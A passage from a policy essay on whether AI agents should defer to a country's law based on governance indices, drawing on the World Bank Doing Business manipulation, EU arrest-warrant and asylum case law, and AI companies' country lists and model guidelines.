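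Governments still work hard to qualify. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). The country passed 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than it needed, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026). MCC has also been studying whether a Liberian programme would bring "American returns" through critical minerals. A country can be excluded because of its scorecard, but political and commercial judgements now play a large part in selection.

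### Did countries reform to qualify?

MCC has long claimed that governments improve their policies in the hope of a grant, which it calls the "MCC effect". If the effect is real, an AI provider might hope that governments would also reform to earn its agents' deference.

Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc tested the claim early on, in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2006). They compared countries that could apply for MCC money with countries that could not, before and after the agency's creation. Potential recipients improved on 25% more indicators than the control group. The study had only a couple of years of data, and a better score doesn't always mean a better policy.

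In *Does Conditionality Work?* (2012), Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher looked only at corruption, using a similar comparison with an additional control. They found a strong improvement just after Bush announced the agency. The incentive seemed to weaken later, as countries became less sure when they would get money and how much.

Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice instead asked policymakers and aid practitioners what had influenced reforms in their countries. Respondents considered MCC's eligibility criteria especially influential on fiscal policy, business registration and corruption, but much less so on democratic rights, according to Devex's *Does the MCC effect exist?*. These answers measure perceived influence, which people who dealt with MCC may have overestimated. The pattern is still plausible, because freeing the press is more likely to threaten a government's hold on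 power than speeding up company registration.

That is discouraging for a provider, because the newspaper's source depends on independent judges and tolerance of criticism, which a government is least likely to accept in exchange for a better score.

### How China gained seven places

Doing Business ranked about 190 economies by how easily a local company could operate. It covered regulation in areas such as starting a company, obtaining credit, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. Local experts described how the rules would apply to a standard imaginary firm, usually in the country's largest city. For the most populous countries, the Bank used two cities.

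In October 2017, the staff finished the 2018 edition with China in 85th place, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time, and Chinese officials had complained about the country's ranking for months.

The World Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what happened next. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes about two weeks of attempts to improve the result. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, started the effort, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, then took over.

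| Option | Result for China | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data alone | 85th | staff approved this version for printing on 16 October |
| Add Hong Kong's data | 70th | Georgieva ruled it out for political reasons |
| Use only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | higher, but similar countries would rise too | staff judged it unworkable |
| Change three data points | 78th | the Bank published this version on 31 October |

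The three data points concerned starting a business, paying taxes and the legal rights of lenders and borrowers. Changing them raised China's score by nearly one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places. Staff looked for items that were open to "reasonable question" and where a change would do the least damage to other countries' data. One was a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, so the team could defend giving China more credit for it. No other country's score would change, because the law was unique to China.

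An outside auditor examining only that decision might well have found it reasonable. The misconduct was choosing the interpretation for its effect on the ranking. Democracy and rule-of-law indices require many more such judgements than counting the days it takes to register a company.

### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan

The 2020 edition included a list of the countries that had improved most. In the draft, Jordan ranked first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business and by then a senior manager, told the staff to find a way to move Jordan down. According to one manager, Djankov thought the report would lose credibility if a country with Jordan's economic and social troubles came first.

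A staff member went to Jordan and found the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for the treatment of debts and shortening the estimated time to comply with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so its data changed too, though its overall rank did not.

Azerbaijan, by contrast, was ranked too low. Djankov told the staff to scrutinise its data, and the country appeared in 34th place, which the Bank later corrected to 28th. An index can therefore rank a country too low as well as too high, and the government affected may have no way of knowing.

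NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* quotes the investigators' finding that there were two kinds of pressure over China. Kim's aides pressed staff to find a way to improve the country's ranking, while Georgieva and Djankov pushed for changes to particular data. Employees also described a toxic atmosphere and a fear of retaliation. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, and after a disappointing result in the 2019 edition, its staff tried to build Doing Business into those contracts. The Bank was therefore scoring countries while charging governments for help to improve their scores.

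Governments had lobbied for better rankings, as they commonly do, and the Bank's managers responded with changes to the data at a time when they needed China's cooperation. The investigators did not accuse Chinese or other officials of impropriety.

### The replies, and the end of the ranking

Georgieva, who by 2021 was head of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to the news agency report *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe*. In October 2021, the Fund's board heard her and the investigators, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in her job. Kim told the investigators that he had given China the same answer as every country that complained, that the method might need updating but reforms were the way to rise in the ranking. Djankov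 didn't remember the email in which he had approved the Chinese changes, and said the idea of changing the Saudi data came from two other senior officials.

The evidence that staff altered the data is very strong, because the Bank's own review reached the same conclusion and published corrections. It is less certain who was responsible. The investigators collected about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen people, but some of their account of what managers intended depends on subordinates' impressions. They also couldn't recover messages from phones that the Bank had wiped when employees left or changed devices.

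The Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process* audit describes three layers of data review, followed by comments from the rest of the Bank, but the irregular changes were made after the institutional review. Members of the Doing Business team reported them in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the Chinese change. The Bank suspended publication that August, announcing the decision in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020), and cancelled the series in September 2021. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist until early 2018, had raised concerns about manipulation, and argues in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that these events proved him right.

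An outside panel that reviewed the method told the Bank to stop selling countries advice on how to raise their scores. The successor to Doing Business, called Business Ready or B-READY, was first published in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It combines experts' answers with surveys of companies, and the Bank publishes detailed data so outsiders can recalculate the results. B-READY has separate scores by topic and by type of measure, but no overall ranking.

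Publishing separate scores without an overall ranking leaves governments less to fight over, since none can drop in rank. But anyone can still average the scores, and the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* points out that MCC already uses B-READY data on its scorecard. Published data make later changes easier to detect, but they don't show why an analyst chose one defensible answer over another.

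### Why governments care about ratings

Political scientists have tried to explain why governments respond to ratings that have no legal force. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades countries. Governments were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and more likely still if it put them on a watch list.

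Kelley and Simmons describe several ways this pressure works. A bad grade gives a government's domestic critics an argument, embarrasses officials in front of their foreign counterparts, and may influence investors or donors. These effects all depend on comparison, so a rank can have more effect than the detailed report behind it.

*The Power of Ranking* (2019), which they wrote with Rush Doshi, concluded that governments changed their business regulations in response to being publicly ranked by Doing Business. India was one of its cases. The same government that dismissed foreign ratings of its democracy made its Doing Business rank a national goal, and India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank measured India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so changes in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank.

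Alexander Cooley and Jack Snyder are more sceptical in *Ranking the World* (2015), a collection of essays on the organisations that grade states. They emphasise that raters have their own interests. Besides informing the public, a rating can promote a cause, help regulate governments from outside and build the rater's reputation. Raters may also present disputed ideas about good government as technical measurements. In the same book, Sam Schueth describes how American-funded consultants helped Georgia choose reforms that would raise its Doing Business rank, which climbed from 112th to 18th in about two years.

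The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Quick company registration, for example, may be a sign of a competent administration, but once a government is trying to climb a ranking, it may only be a sign that the government knows what the ranking counts.

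The law describes a tendency, and some responses to a score are real improvements. Georgian entrepreneurs really could register a company faster, whatever the government's motive. A score stays mostly useful when the easiest way to raise it is to improve what it measures, and becomes less useful when a government can raise it more easily by changing a statute nobody applies or by influencing the scorers.

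### What higher stakes would do to the indices

If AI agents deferred only to the laws of countries that scored above a threshold, a government that fell below it would face millions of agents that no longer treated its laws as reasons to act. Many governments would restrict the agents, and their people would lose access to them. In an economy that relied on capable agents, this could do far more economic damage than losing an aid compact or falling in a business ranking. Governments close to the threshold would have the strongest motive to pressure index makers.

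MCC's 2027 budget request describes work to prepare poorer countries to adopt American AI technology, and a planned programme in Tonga could promote technology standards aligned with those of the US. A country's scores could then affect both its chances of getting help to adopt AI and how agents treat its laws afterwards.

A government can affect its score without bribing anyone. Under Rule W, it could improve its average by speeding up permits or reducing street crime, without reforming political trials. It could also refuse to allow polls. If the World Justice Project then had to drop the country, the provider's default for missing scores would apply. A generous default would reward repressive governments for leaving the index, and a strict one would punish people in countries that the project can't afford to survey.

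V-Dem publishes individual experts' answers, which gives some protection because outsiders could find a mismatch if staff changed a score after coding. Freedom House's consensus scores offer less protection, since outsiders can't distinguish a late political change from an ordinary revision in a meeting. Neither approach helps much if someone pressures the experts before they answer. A provider could reasonably require the publisher of any index it uses to freeze the data before managers see the rankings, log every later change with a reason, and let staff report interference to someone outside the organisation.

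The World Bank's managers distorted their own index because the Bank had something to gain from a member country's goodwill. An AI provider that paid for an index affecting its markets would be in a similar position to that country. It wouldn't have to ask for a particular score. If a downgrade would stop the provider's agents from deferring to the law of a country where the provider earned a tenth of its revenue, the index maker's fundraisers would know that the downgrade could put their funding at risk.

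Refusing all support has a drawback too, since small budgets lead to old polls and short reports. Kenny faced a version of this problem in 2016, when he wanted MCC to pay for better surveys of bribery. He proposed keeping the existing questions and having a trusted independent organisation run the survey. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund whose trustees supported several indices for fixed periods, with no company able to withdraw its money after an unwelcome result. A common fund wouldn't protect against interests the companies share, such as keeping large markets open.

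A provider could also keep its exact threshold secret so that governments wouldn't know how much they needed to improve. But people would then be unable to predict how an agent would treat their country's law, and the provider could change the threshold without anyone noticing. Discretion has the same drawback. MCC's board needed it to avoid punishing countries for noise in their scores, but it now also lets American commercial interests influence the board's decisions.

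## How European courts decide whether to trust another country's courts

European judges regularly decide whether to rely on another country's courts without using a score. Under the European Arrest Warrant, a court in one EU member state can ask a court in another to arrest someone and hand them over to stand trial or serve a sentence. The warrant replaced a slower and more complicated extradition system between member states.

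The court that receives a warrant must normally carry it out. It can refuse only on grounds listed in EU law, and except in rare cases it may not check whether the other country has respected the person's fundamental rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, calls this mutual trust. A judge in Dublin who hands over a suspect at a Polish court's request, whatever she thinks of the charge, is deferring to a foreign legal order. The principle assumes that criminal courts in every member state are independent.

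### The LM case and the two-step test

In May 2017 Irish police arrested Artur Celmer, whom Polish courts wanted to try for drug trafficking. He objected that Poland had changed its judiciary so much that he would not get a fair trial. The High Court in Dublin found that Poland's justice system as a whole no longer operated under the rule of law. The justice minister had also become the chief prosecutor and could discipline the presidents of courts. A compulsory retirement rule affected the Supreme Court, and political appointees would dominate the council that helps choose judges. The High Court asked the CJEU whether, given this finding, it still had to examine the risk to Celmer himself.

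The CJEU answered that it did. The CJEU's *Minister for Justice and Equality (Deficiencies in the system of justice)* (2018), usually called the LM judgment after the letters that stand for Celmer's name, sets out two steps:

1. The judge decides whether defects in the other country's judiciary create a real risk of unfair trials there.
2. If so, the judge decides whether there are substantial grounds for believing that this particular person would face that risk.

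At the individual step, the judge considers whether the defects affect the courts that would try the case. She then looks at the suspect's situation, the alleged offence and the circumstances behind the warrant. She must ask the court that issued the warrant for any information she needs. If the answers don't rule out the risk, she must refuse the surrender.

A judge can skip the individual step only if the EU has suspended the warrant system for the country concerned. The European Council, made up of national leaders, must first decide unanimously that the country is seriously and persistently violating the EU's basic values. It never did so for Poland. Vandamme (2021), in *The two-step can't be the quick step*, describes the frustration this political stalemate caused.

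### The evidence about a country

The CJEU requires evidence about the country's courts to be "objective, reliable, specific and properly updated". In LM it singled out the European Commission's December 2017 proposal that member states find a clear risk to the rule of law in Poland. The proposal examined the new Polish laws in detail and cited the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe.

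Four years later, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in X and Y added other kinds of evidence, including a resolution by Poland's Supreme Court, earlier European judgments about Polish judges, and Polish constitutional rulings that rejected the authority of European courts. The Dutch judges who had referred the case also knew of a list of 384 judges whom Poland had appointed through the politicised council.

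The CJEU's list of evidence does not include index scores. The list is open-ended, so a judge could probably consider one, but a score would fit poorly with the requirement that evidence be "specific" and "properly updated". Some of the World Justice Project's polls are many years old, and no index score shows which statute or dismissal weakened the courts. The Polish government could dispute the Commission's claims one by one, which it could not do with an index score.

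Freedom House rated Poland Free throughout this period, so an agent following Rule F would also have missed the problem and deferred to Polish law without any further check. V-Dem no longer classed Poland as a liberal democracy, so an agent following Rule V would have erred in the other direction, giving no weight even to a Polish burglary conviction.

### What happened to the suspects

The High Court in Dublin asked Poland for more information and ruled in November 2018 that Celmer could be sent there. Ireland's Supreme Court unanimously dismissed his appeal, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*.

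In 2020 the Amsterdam District Court, which handles Dutch surrender cases, asked the CJEU whether the continuing decline of Poland's judiciary now justified refusing surrender automatically. The cases concerned two men known as L and P. The CJEU again required an individual assessment. Its press release, *The existence of evidence of systemic or generalised deficiencies concerning judicial independence* (2020), explains that even worsening defects don't in themselves justify refusing every Polish warrant.

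| Person | Wanted for | Evidence about his own case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celmer | trial on drug charges | Poland's deputy justice minister had called him a "dangerous criminal" | surrender ordered |
| P | a prison sentence from 2018 | he did not argue that his trial had been unfair | surrender allowed, 27 January 2021 |
| L | trial on drug charges | disciplinary cases against judges of the courts that would try him; a memorandum to all Polish prosecutors discussing his case | surrender refused, 10 February 2021 |

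The Amsterdam judges decided the cases of P and L two weeks apart and held the same opinion of Poland's judiciary in both. In the Amsterdam District Court's *International Legal Assistance Division allows surrender to Poland to serve prison sentence* (2021), they stressed that this opinion concerned the system in which Polish judges worked, not the individual judges. A country score would have led to the same answer for both men.

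L's case was unusual. At least two judges of the courts that would hear it, one of them a court president, faced proceedings before a disciplinary chamber that was not reliably independent. The Polish authorities had also answered only some of the Dutch court's questions. The Amsterdam District Court's *International Legal Assistance Division decides against surrender of a Polish accused* (2021) adds that the referral to the CJEU had drawn the attention of Polish politicians and officials to L, so his legal challenge had helped create the risk that prevented his surrender. Celmer's case had also attracted political attention, but the Irish judges did not think that was enough to refuse surrender. Careful judges can reach different results with this test, even when the suspects are similar.

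The case of X and Y was harder. Poland wanted X to serve a two-year sentence for extortion and threats, and it wanted to try Y. The Dutch judges thought there was a real risk that improperly appointed judges had convicted X or would try Y. Polish courts assign cases at random, so Y could not find out who his judges would be. Since February 2020, Polish law had also prevented defendants from effectively challenging a judge's appointment.

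The CJEU still required evidence about the suspect's own case. The suspect had to show more than that the politicised council had proposed a judge, such as that the justice minister had temporarily assigned the judge to that court and could end the assignment at any time without giving reasons. If the evidence pointed to a problem but did not prove it, the Dutch court had to ask Poland for more information, and could count a failure to cooperate against Poland. In July 2022 the CJEU applied the two-step test again in *W O and J L v Minister for Justice and Equality*, after Ireland's Supreme Court had asked about the same difficulty of not knowing the judges in advance.

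### Is the individual step too hard?

Fair Trials, a group that campaigns for defendants' rights, describes the individual step as "practically impossible to meet" in *Amsterdam court rejects Polish European Arrest Warrant request*. It points out that suspects have to predict how a court will treat them, often without a lawyer or access to information in the country that wants them. Courts do sometimes refuse, as in L's case and a German case reported in Rule of Law's *A German court refuses to extradite a German citizen to Poland*.

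The test also works best when political pressure leaves evidence, such as the memorandum and disciplinary cases that L could point to. A judge who convicts because she is afraid of losing her post may leave none, and a government that has thoroughly frightened its judges has less need to write memoranda. The suspects in greatest danger may therefore find it hardest to prove that danger.

The CJEU's main reply is that automatic refusal would let people escape punishment. Someone convicted of extortion in Poland could avoid prison by moving to the Netherlands, even if no politician had taken an interest in the case. Refusal also affects victims' rights, and the CJEU cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment that requires a sufficient factual basis for refusing surrender. Automatic refusal would also suspend the warrant system for a whole country, a decision that the EU treaties leave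 to national leaders. It would penalise Polish judges who were still deciding cases honestly, along with everyone who relied on them.

This is a convincing reason to examine each case, but it doesn't justify putting so much of the burden of proof on the suspect. The CJEU could have kept the individual step but, once there was strong evidence against the system, required Poland to show that the particular court was independent. The duty it imposes to request information relieves the suspect of some of the burden, but the suspect usually has to produce specific evidence first.

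### Safe countries of origin

EU asylum law comes closer to sorting countries by list than the arrest warrant system does. If a country is on a list of "safe countries of origin", officials presume that its citizens don't need protection and process their asylum claims faster, sometimes while holding them at the border. Each applicant can still try to show that the presumption is wrong in their case.

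In October 2024 Italy put its list, which included Bangladesh, into an act of parliament that did not identify the information the list was based on. Italian authorities rescued two Bangladeshi men at sea, took them to a detention centre in Albania, and rejected their claims there under the fast procedure. The men challenged the decision before a court in Rome, which referred the case to the CJEU.

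The CJEU's *International protection* (2025), a press release on the August 2025 judgment, explains that a parliament may write a list of safe countries of origin into law, but courts must be able to review it. Both the applicant and the court need access to the sources behind the list. A court may also use information it finds itself, if it is reliable and both sides can comment on it. *How to determine the safety in a country of origin* argues that an applicant who doesn't know why officials consider a country safe has almost no chance of showing that it isn't safe for him.

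The CJEU also ruled that Italy could not list a country as safe if it was unsafe for some categories of people. That part of the ruling applied only until 12 June 2026, when a new regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) took effect. Lists can now make exceptions for regions and for clearly identifiable groups. Officials must consider how a country applies its laws, whether it respects basic rights and whether people have effective remedies. The regulation names the UN refugee agency and the EU's asylum agency among the sources to use. It neither mentions nor excludes democracy or rule-of-law indices.

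The EU now has its own list as well. It names Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt, India, Kosovo, Morocco and Tunisia, according to *Council of the EU adopts first common list of safe countries* (2026) by the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA. Countries that are candidates for EU membership also count as safe, with some exceptions. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a listing is no absolute guarantee of safety, and officials must still examine each claim.

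Egypt shows how far an official list can differ from the indices. Under the regulation, a country's safety depends partly on how it applies its law "within a democratic system", yet Freedom House has long rated Egypt Not Free. The legislators' explanation relies heavily on the treaties Egypt has ratified and on its plans for reform, though it acknowledges that Egypt still has to carry them out. The legislators also wanted to speed up procedures, and in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Asylum policy*, Alessandro Ciriani, who led the European Parliament's work on the list, calls it "a practical instrument" for doing so.

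Diplomacy also affects the exceptions. A candidate country stops counting as safe if an armed conflict there seriously threatens civilians, but the Commission needs the member states' governments to approve before it announces this. The stated reason is the possible effect on foreign relations.

### The 20% recognition rate

The new asylum rules also contain a numerical cutoff. Officials use the fast procedure for applicants from any country whose recognition rate is 20% or lower, according to EU Monitor. The recognition rate is the share of that country's applicants who receive protection across the EU. It comes from the latest annual figures and counts only initial decisions, according to EU Law Analysis (2025). Officials can disregard the rate if the country has changed significantly since then, or if the rate doesn't represent the needs of the applicant's group.

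To see why the second safeguard matters, suppose officials decide 1,000 claims from one country. Fifty applicants belong to a persecuted minority, and only they receive protection. The recognition rate is 5%, so all 1,000 get the fast procedure, including the fifty in real danger.

The rate depends on how European officials behave as well as on conditions abroad. If fast procedures lead officials to miss some genuine claims, the rate falls, which appears to confirm that the country is safe. An AI provider would create the same problem if it judged a country's law by how often its own agents had refused to follow it.

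National governments evidently considered more than the recognition rate when they made their own lists of safe countries. Kosovo and Colombia both had a rate of 5% in 2024, but 16 member states listed Kosovo as safe and none listed Colombia.

### What an AI agent could borrow

A provider could use an index to decide how closely the agent should examine a demand, the way European judges use evidence about a country's courts. If a country scored low for judicial independence, its law would still count, but the agent would check whether a judge had approved the demand, whether the newspaper could challenge it before complying, whether officials had commented on the case, and whether the alleged offence was a form of criticism.

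This would make errors in the scores much less harmful. If a country slipped just below the cutoff, the newspaper's agent would still file the paper's tax returns, but would ask more questions when the police wanted the name of a source.

But the agent should not extend the EU's presumption of trust to countries that score well. EU members have accepted common standards and a common court, the CJEU, that can rule against any of them, as it did in 2021 over Poland's disciplinary system for judges. AI providers have no such arrangement with the countries where their agents work. Since a score rates a country and not its individual laws, the agent should at least briefly check any demand that could send someone to prison, whatever the country's score.

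In a country with weak courts, the burden of proof should also shift to the official, and the agent should withhold the source's name until the official shows that the demand is legitimate. Celmer and L knew about the warrants and had lawyers, but the newspaper's source may not know that anyone has asked for her name. The impunity argument is also weaker here, because the editor can still send a file that the agent declines to send, whereas a suspect may escape trial altogether if a Dutch court refuses a surrender.

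Asylum law offers two further safeguards. A provider could publish the evidence behind each country's rating and let governments and users contest it, as the Italian ruling requires for safe-country lists. It could also copy the rule for sudden changes in a country's conditions. The Commission must suspend a country from the EU list for six months if conditions there no longer meet the criteria, and the suspension lapses unless the Commission proposes permanent removal within three months. A provider with a similar rule could react to a coup within days instead of waiting for next year's index, and would soon have to justify the change or reverse it.

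Closer scrutiny is worthless if it never changes the result, which is essentially Fair Trials' complaint about the individual step. A provider could test for this by publishing how often its agents still comply with sensitive demands after the extra checks.

### What an agent lacks

The Irish High Court heard lawyers for both sides, wrote to Poland and took about 18 months from Celmer's arrest to decide that it could send him there. An agent may have to respond within minutes, using the official's letter and whatever the editor tells it. Either of them may misrepresent whether the case is a routine fraud investigation or persecution. The agent can't question them under oath, and it doesn't hear from the source.

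An agent's mistakes are also harder to correct. Celmer could appeal to Ireland's Supreme Court before he could be handed over, but once an agent has given the police a source's name, no appeal can undo the disclosure. Refusing to comply is usually easier to reverse, although a missed deadline can lead to a fine or a police search.

An agent should therefore have a narrower role than a judge. When the extra checks raise serious doubts, it could keep the file where it is, tell the editor about the deadline and recommend a lawyer. Someone who can go to court would then make the decision. Where judges are afraid to rule against the police, this protects the source only if the editor is willing to risk prison.

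## How AI companies sort countries now, and their standing to do so

AI companies already sort countries when they decide where to sell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of the places where people may use their models, and turn away customers from everywhere else. These lists determine who can use an agent but don't affect how it treats local law. They do show which differences between countries American AI companies have been willing to act on. None of the three lists cites an index.

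### Three lists set against Freedom House's ratings

In Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, Saudi Arabia and China both score 9 out of 100 for 2026. All three companies serve Saudi Arabia, and none serves China.

The table extends the comparison to all 59 countries rated Not Free. It uses Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* and Google's list of regions where it offers its Gemini models to developers, as they stood between April and June 2026.

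| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Free countries served, out of 59 | 38 | 51 | 50 |
| Left out, among the 20 that score 10 or less | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Left out, among the 39 that score above 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

All three leave out Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Russia, with 12 points, scores higher than five countries that all three serve: Saudi Arabia (9), Azerbaijan (6), Tajikistan (5), Equatorial Guinea (5) and Turkmenistan (1). South Sudan is the only country that scores lower than Turkmenistan.

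Anthropic's list follows the scores most closely, leaving out three-quarters of the lowest-scoring group and about 15% of the rest. That doesn't prove that Anthropic considers repression when choosing countries. Many of the lowest-scoring countries are also at war or under sanctions, and of the five that Anthropic serves, four export oil or gas.

Some freer places are missing from the companies' lists too. Hong Kong is Partly Free and passes Rule W, but none of the companies serves it, probably because they group it with China. Kosovo, with 61 points, is on Google's list but not on the other two.

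The companies explain little of this. OpenAI says it doesn't publish a separate list of the places it excludes, so readers have to work out which countries are missing. The same eight Not Free countries are missing from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, which covers the consumer product. Google invites developers in unlisted countries to try a different Google service, so its list may understate where people can use Gemini. Google's list includes Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands, which suggests that someone started with a standard list of country codes and deleted the exceptions.

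The restrictions can affect people even after they move to a supported country. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a customer who uses a payment method from outside the supported countries loses access. An exiled Belarusian newspaper in Lithuania, a supported country, could therefore lose its agent if it still paid with a card from a bank in Minsk.

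### Owners and government partners

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its sales restrictions to cover a company's ownership as well as its location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company controlled from a place where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever that company operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such places.

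Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a German publisher. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company only 36% of the publisher. But it controls the holding company, which controls the publisher, so the broader wording about control would probably still exclude the publisher.

Anthropic's main reason is that the law in countries like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. Anthropic also worries that such companies could use Claude's outputs to train competing models. The first reason is a judgement about a legal system, because Anthropic distrusts a customer based on what the government can lawfully order that customer to do. This is close to the question of whether an agent should defer to that government's law.

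As further reasons, the announcement describes China as one of several "authoritarian regions" and calls on AI companies to serve "US and allied strategic interests" and support democratic values. These aims conflict when a repressive state is an American partner. Saudi companies can buy access to Claude, even though their government also has great power over them. The ownership rule, read literally, covers a London subsidiary of a company from Kosovo, where the worry about compelled spying is much weaker.

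In November 2026 OpenAI also announced a partnership with Chile's government to bring AI into public administration, train civil servants and help local start-ups. A US Commerce Department export programme supports the partnership. The first partner in the same series, in May 2025, was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and other companies planned a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Freedom House gives Chile a score of 95 and the Emirates 18. American export policy, which favoured both deals, explains OpenAI's choice of partners better than political freedom does.

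Anthropic has faced a similar choice over investors. In July 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in a memo that taking money from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators, but that the company needed the capital to stay at the forefront of AI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that Anthropic announced in the same week as its ownership rule. The two decisions are consistent, because the rule concerns customers and a minority investor doesn't control the company. But they show that Anthropic weighs a government's repressiveness against other aims.

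### Repression, American law or commerce?

American law probably explains most of the exclusions the companies share. The United States has broad sanctions on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and heavy trade restrictions on Russia and Belarus. It ended its main sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025, but Syria was still missing from all three lists the following spring. A company may therefore keep a country off its list after the main legal reason has gone.

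But the three companies are subject to the same American law, so it can't easily explain why Google serves Venezuela and OpenAI doesn't. It also can't explain why Anthropic is the only one of the three that leaves out 11 Not Free countries, including Ethiopia, Nicaragua and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Commerce may explain some of those 11. Most are poor and several are at war, so they would bring in little revenue and many payment and fraud problems. But commerce doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Anthropic serves Burundi and Chad, which are also very poor. OpenAI seems willing to operate where it earns little. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, it sells advertising in 89 countries, about half of those it serves.

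All three companies stay out of China, one of the world's largest markets, which is the clearest evidence that commercial motives alone don't explain where they operate. They stay out partly because the Chinese government requires public chatbots to pass a review, but Anthropic's announcement shows that security and rivalry matter too.

Most likely, American law and security concerns determine the core of each list, and costs and legal risk determine the rest. Repression seems to matter mainly when the repressive state is also a U.S. rival.

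Moving from these lists to Rule F would therefore be a much bolder step than it looks. Rule F withholds deference from every country that Freedom House doesn't rate Free, which is 107 of the 195 it rates. OpenAI serves 98 of those 107, so if it adopted Rule F, it would treat the law of more than half the countries it serves as having no weight of its own.

### Judging the request instead of the country

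Anthropic uses a different method for its models' conduct. In January 2026 it published a long description of the values and character it wants Claude to have, which it also uses in training. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, want the model to consider whether a particular use of power is legitimate, and suggest three questions:

1. **Process:** does the person or group use methods that people widely recognise as fair, such as winning elections, or rely on fraud, coercion or ways around legal and constitutional limits?
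2. **Accountability:** can elections, courts, a free press or other institutions check this power?
3. **Transparency:** do those involved act openly, or do they depend on concealment?

The model should also consider how much power is at stake, whether anyone could reverse the harm, and whether most of the people affected would approve. The examples of illegitimate conduct include ignoring judicial rulings, postponing required elections indefinitely, and "suppressing, surveilling, or persecuting political dissidents or journalists". Helping with the most flagrant attempts to seize absolute power is one of a few things the model must never do. In most other cases, it uses its own judgement.

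Law still matters in this approach. Askell and Carlsmith list the rule of law, justice systems and legitimate authority among the values the model should weigh, along with privacy and political freedom, and don't rank them. But they write that the model's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them, because laws may fail to prevent abuses of power or may change in ways that make such abuses easier. If a parliament abolished judicial review by a valid statute, the model would still have a reason to support judicial review. Under law-following AI, the model would have a much stronger reason to treat the statute as settling the matter.

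OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives law a more prominent place. OpenAI instructs its models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions for a user, but acknowledges that it is hard to say which laws apply to an increasingly independent AI system. The Model Spec doesn't distinguish good legal systems from bad ones, though it separately prohibits using the models for persecution or mass surveillance. If a repressive state's law requires an agent to take part in persecution, the instruction to comply with the law seems to favour compliance and the prohibition seems to favour refusal, so the result depends on which one OpenAI prioritises.

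### The newspaper's request in three countries

The three questions lead to sensible answers in the clearest cases. In the country with independent courts, the process is fair and judges can check the officials, so the agent has good reason to help the editor comply. In the country where judges fear losing their jobs, the demand fails the accountability question and closely matches one of the listed examples, so the agent should refuse.

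The third country, with honest courts and no real elections, is harder to classify. Its officials are accountable to judges but not to voters, and Askell and Carlsmith don't say how much of one kind of accountability makes up for the lack of the other. The World Justice Project and V-Dem disagree about Singapore for the same reason. An index at least settles such cases with a formula that anyone can read.

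The method also does better in Hong Kong than the three threshold rules, which each treat the two requests the same way. An agent using the method could refuse to identify the source but still file an accurate annual return, because nothing about a company registry suggests an abuse of power.

But an agent can't answer the question about accountability from the official's letter. The answer depends on whether the country's judges are independent and its press is free, and the agent will judge that from its training data, which probably includes news coverage, human rights reports and the indices themselves. So judging the act still involves rating the country, but the agent may not give the same rating twice, and a government that objected to its treatment would have no published score to dispute.

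Askell and Carlsmith prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules fail in situations their makers didn't foresee, but they concede that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage people to exploit it.

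All three conditions apply to the newspaper. A mistake could put the source in prison, the agent may have only a letter as evidence, and officials would soon learn which phrases make a demand sound legitimate. So someone who accepts the general preference for judgement could still want a firm rule here, and the rule need not mention the country. For example, an agent might never disclose a journalist's source unless the editor has seen the demand and confirmed the disclosure. This check would take a Danish newspaper a few minutes, and at a Belarusian one it could keep a source out of prison. The rule wouldn't help if the editor gave in, so the agent would still need some way to judge the worst demands.

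### How models behave in tests

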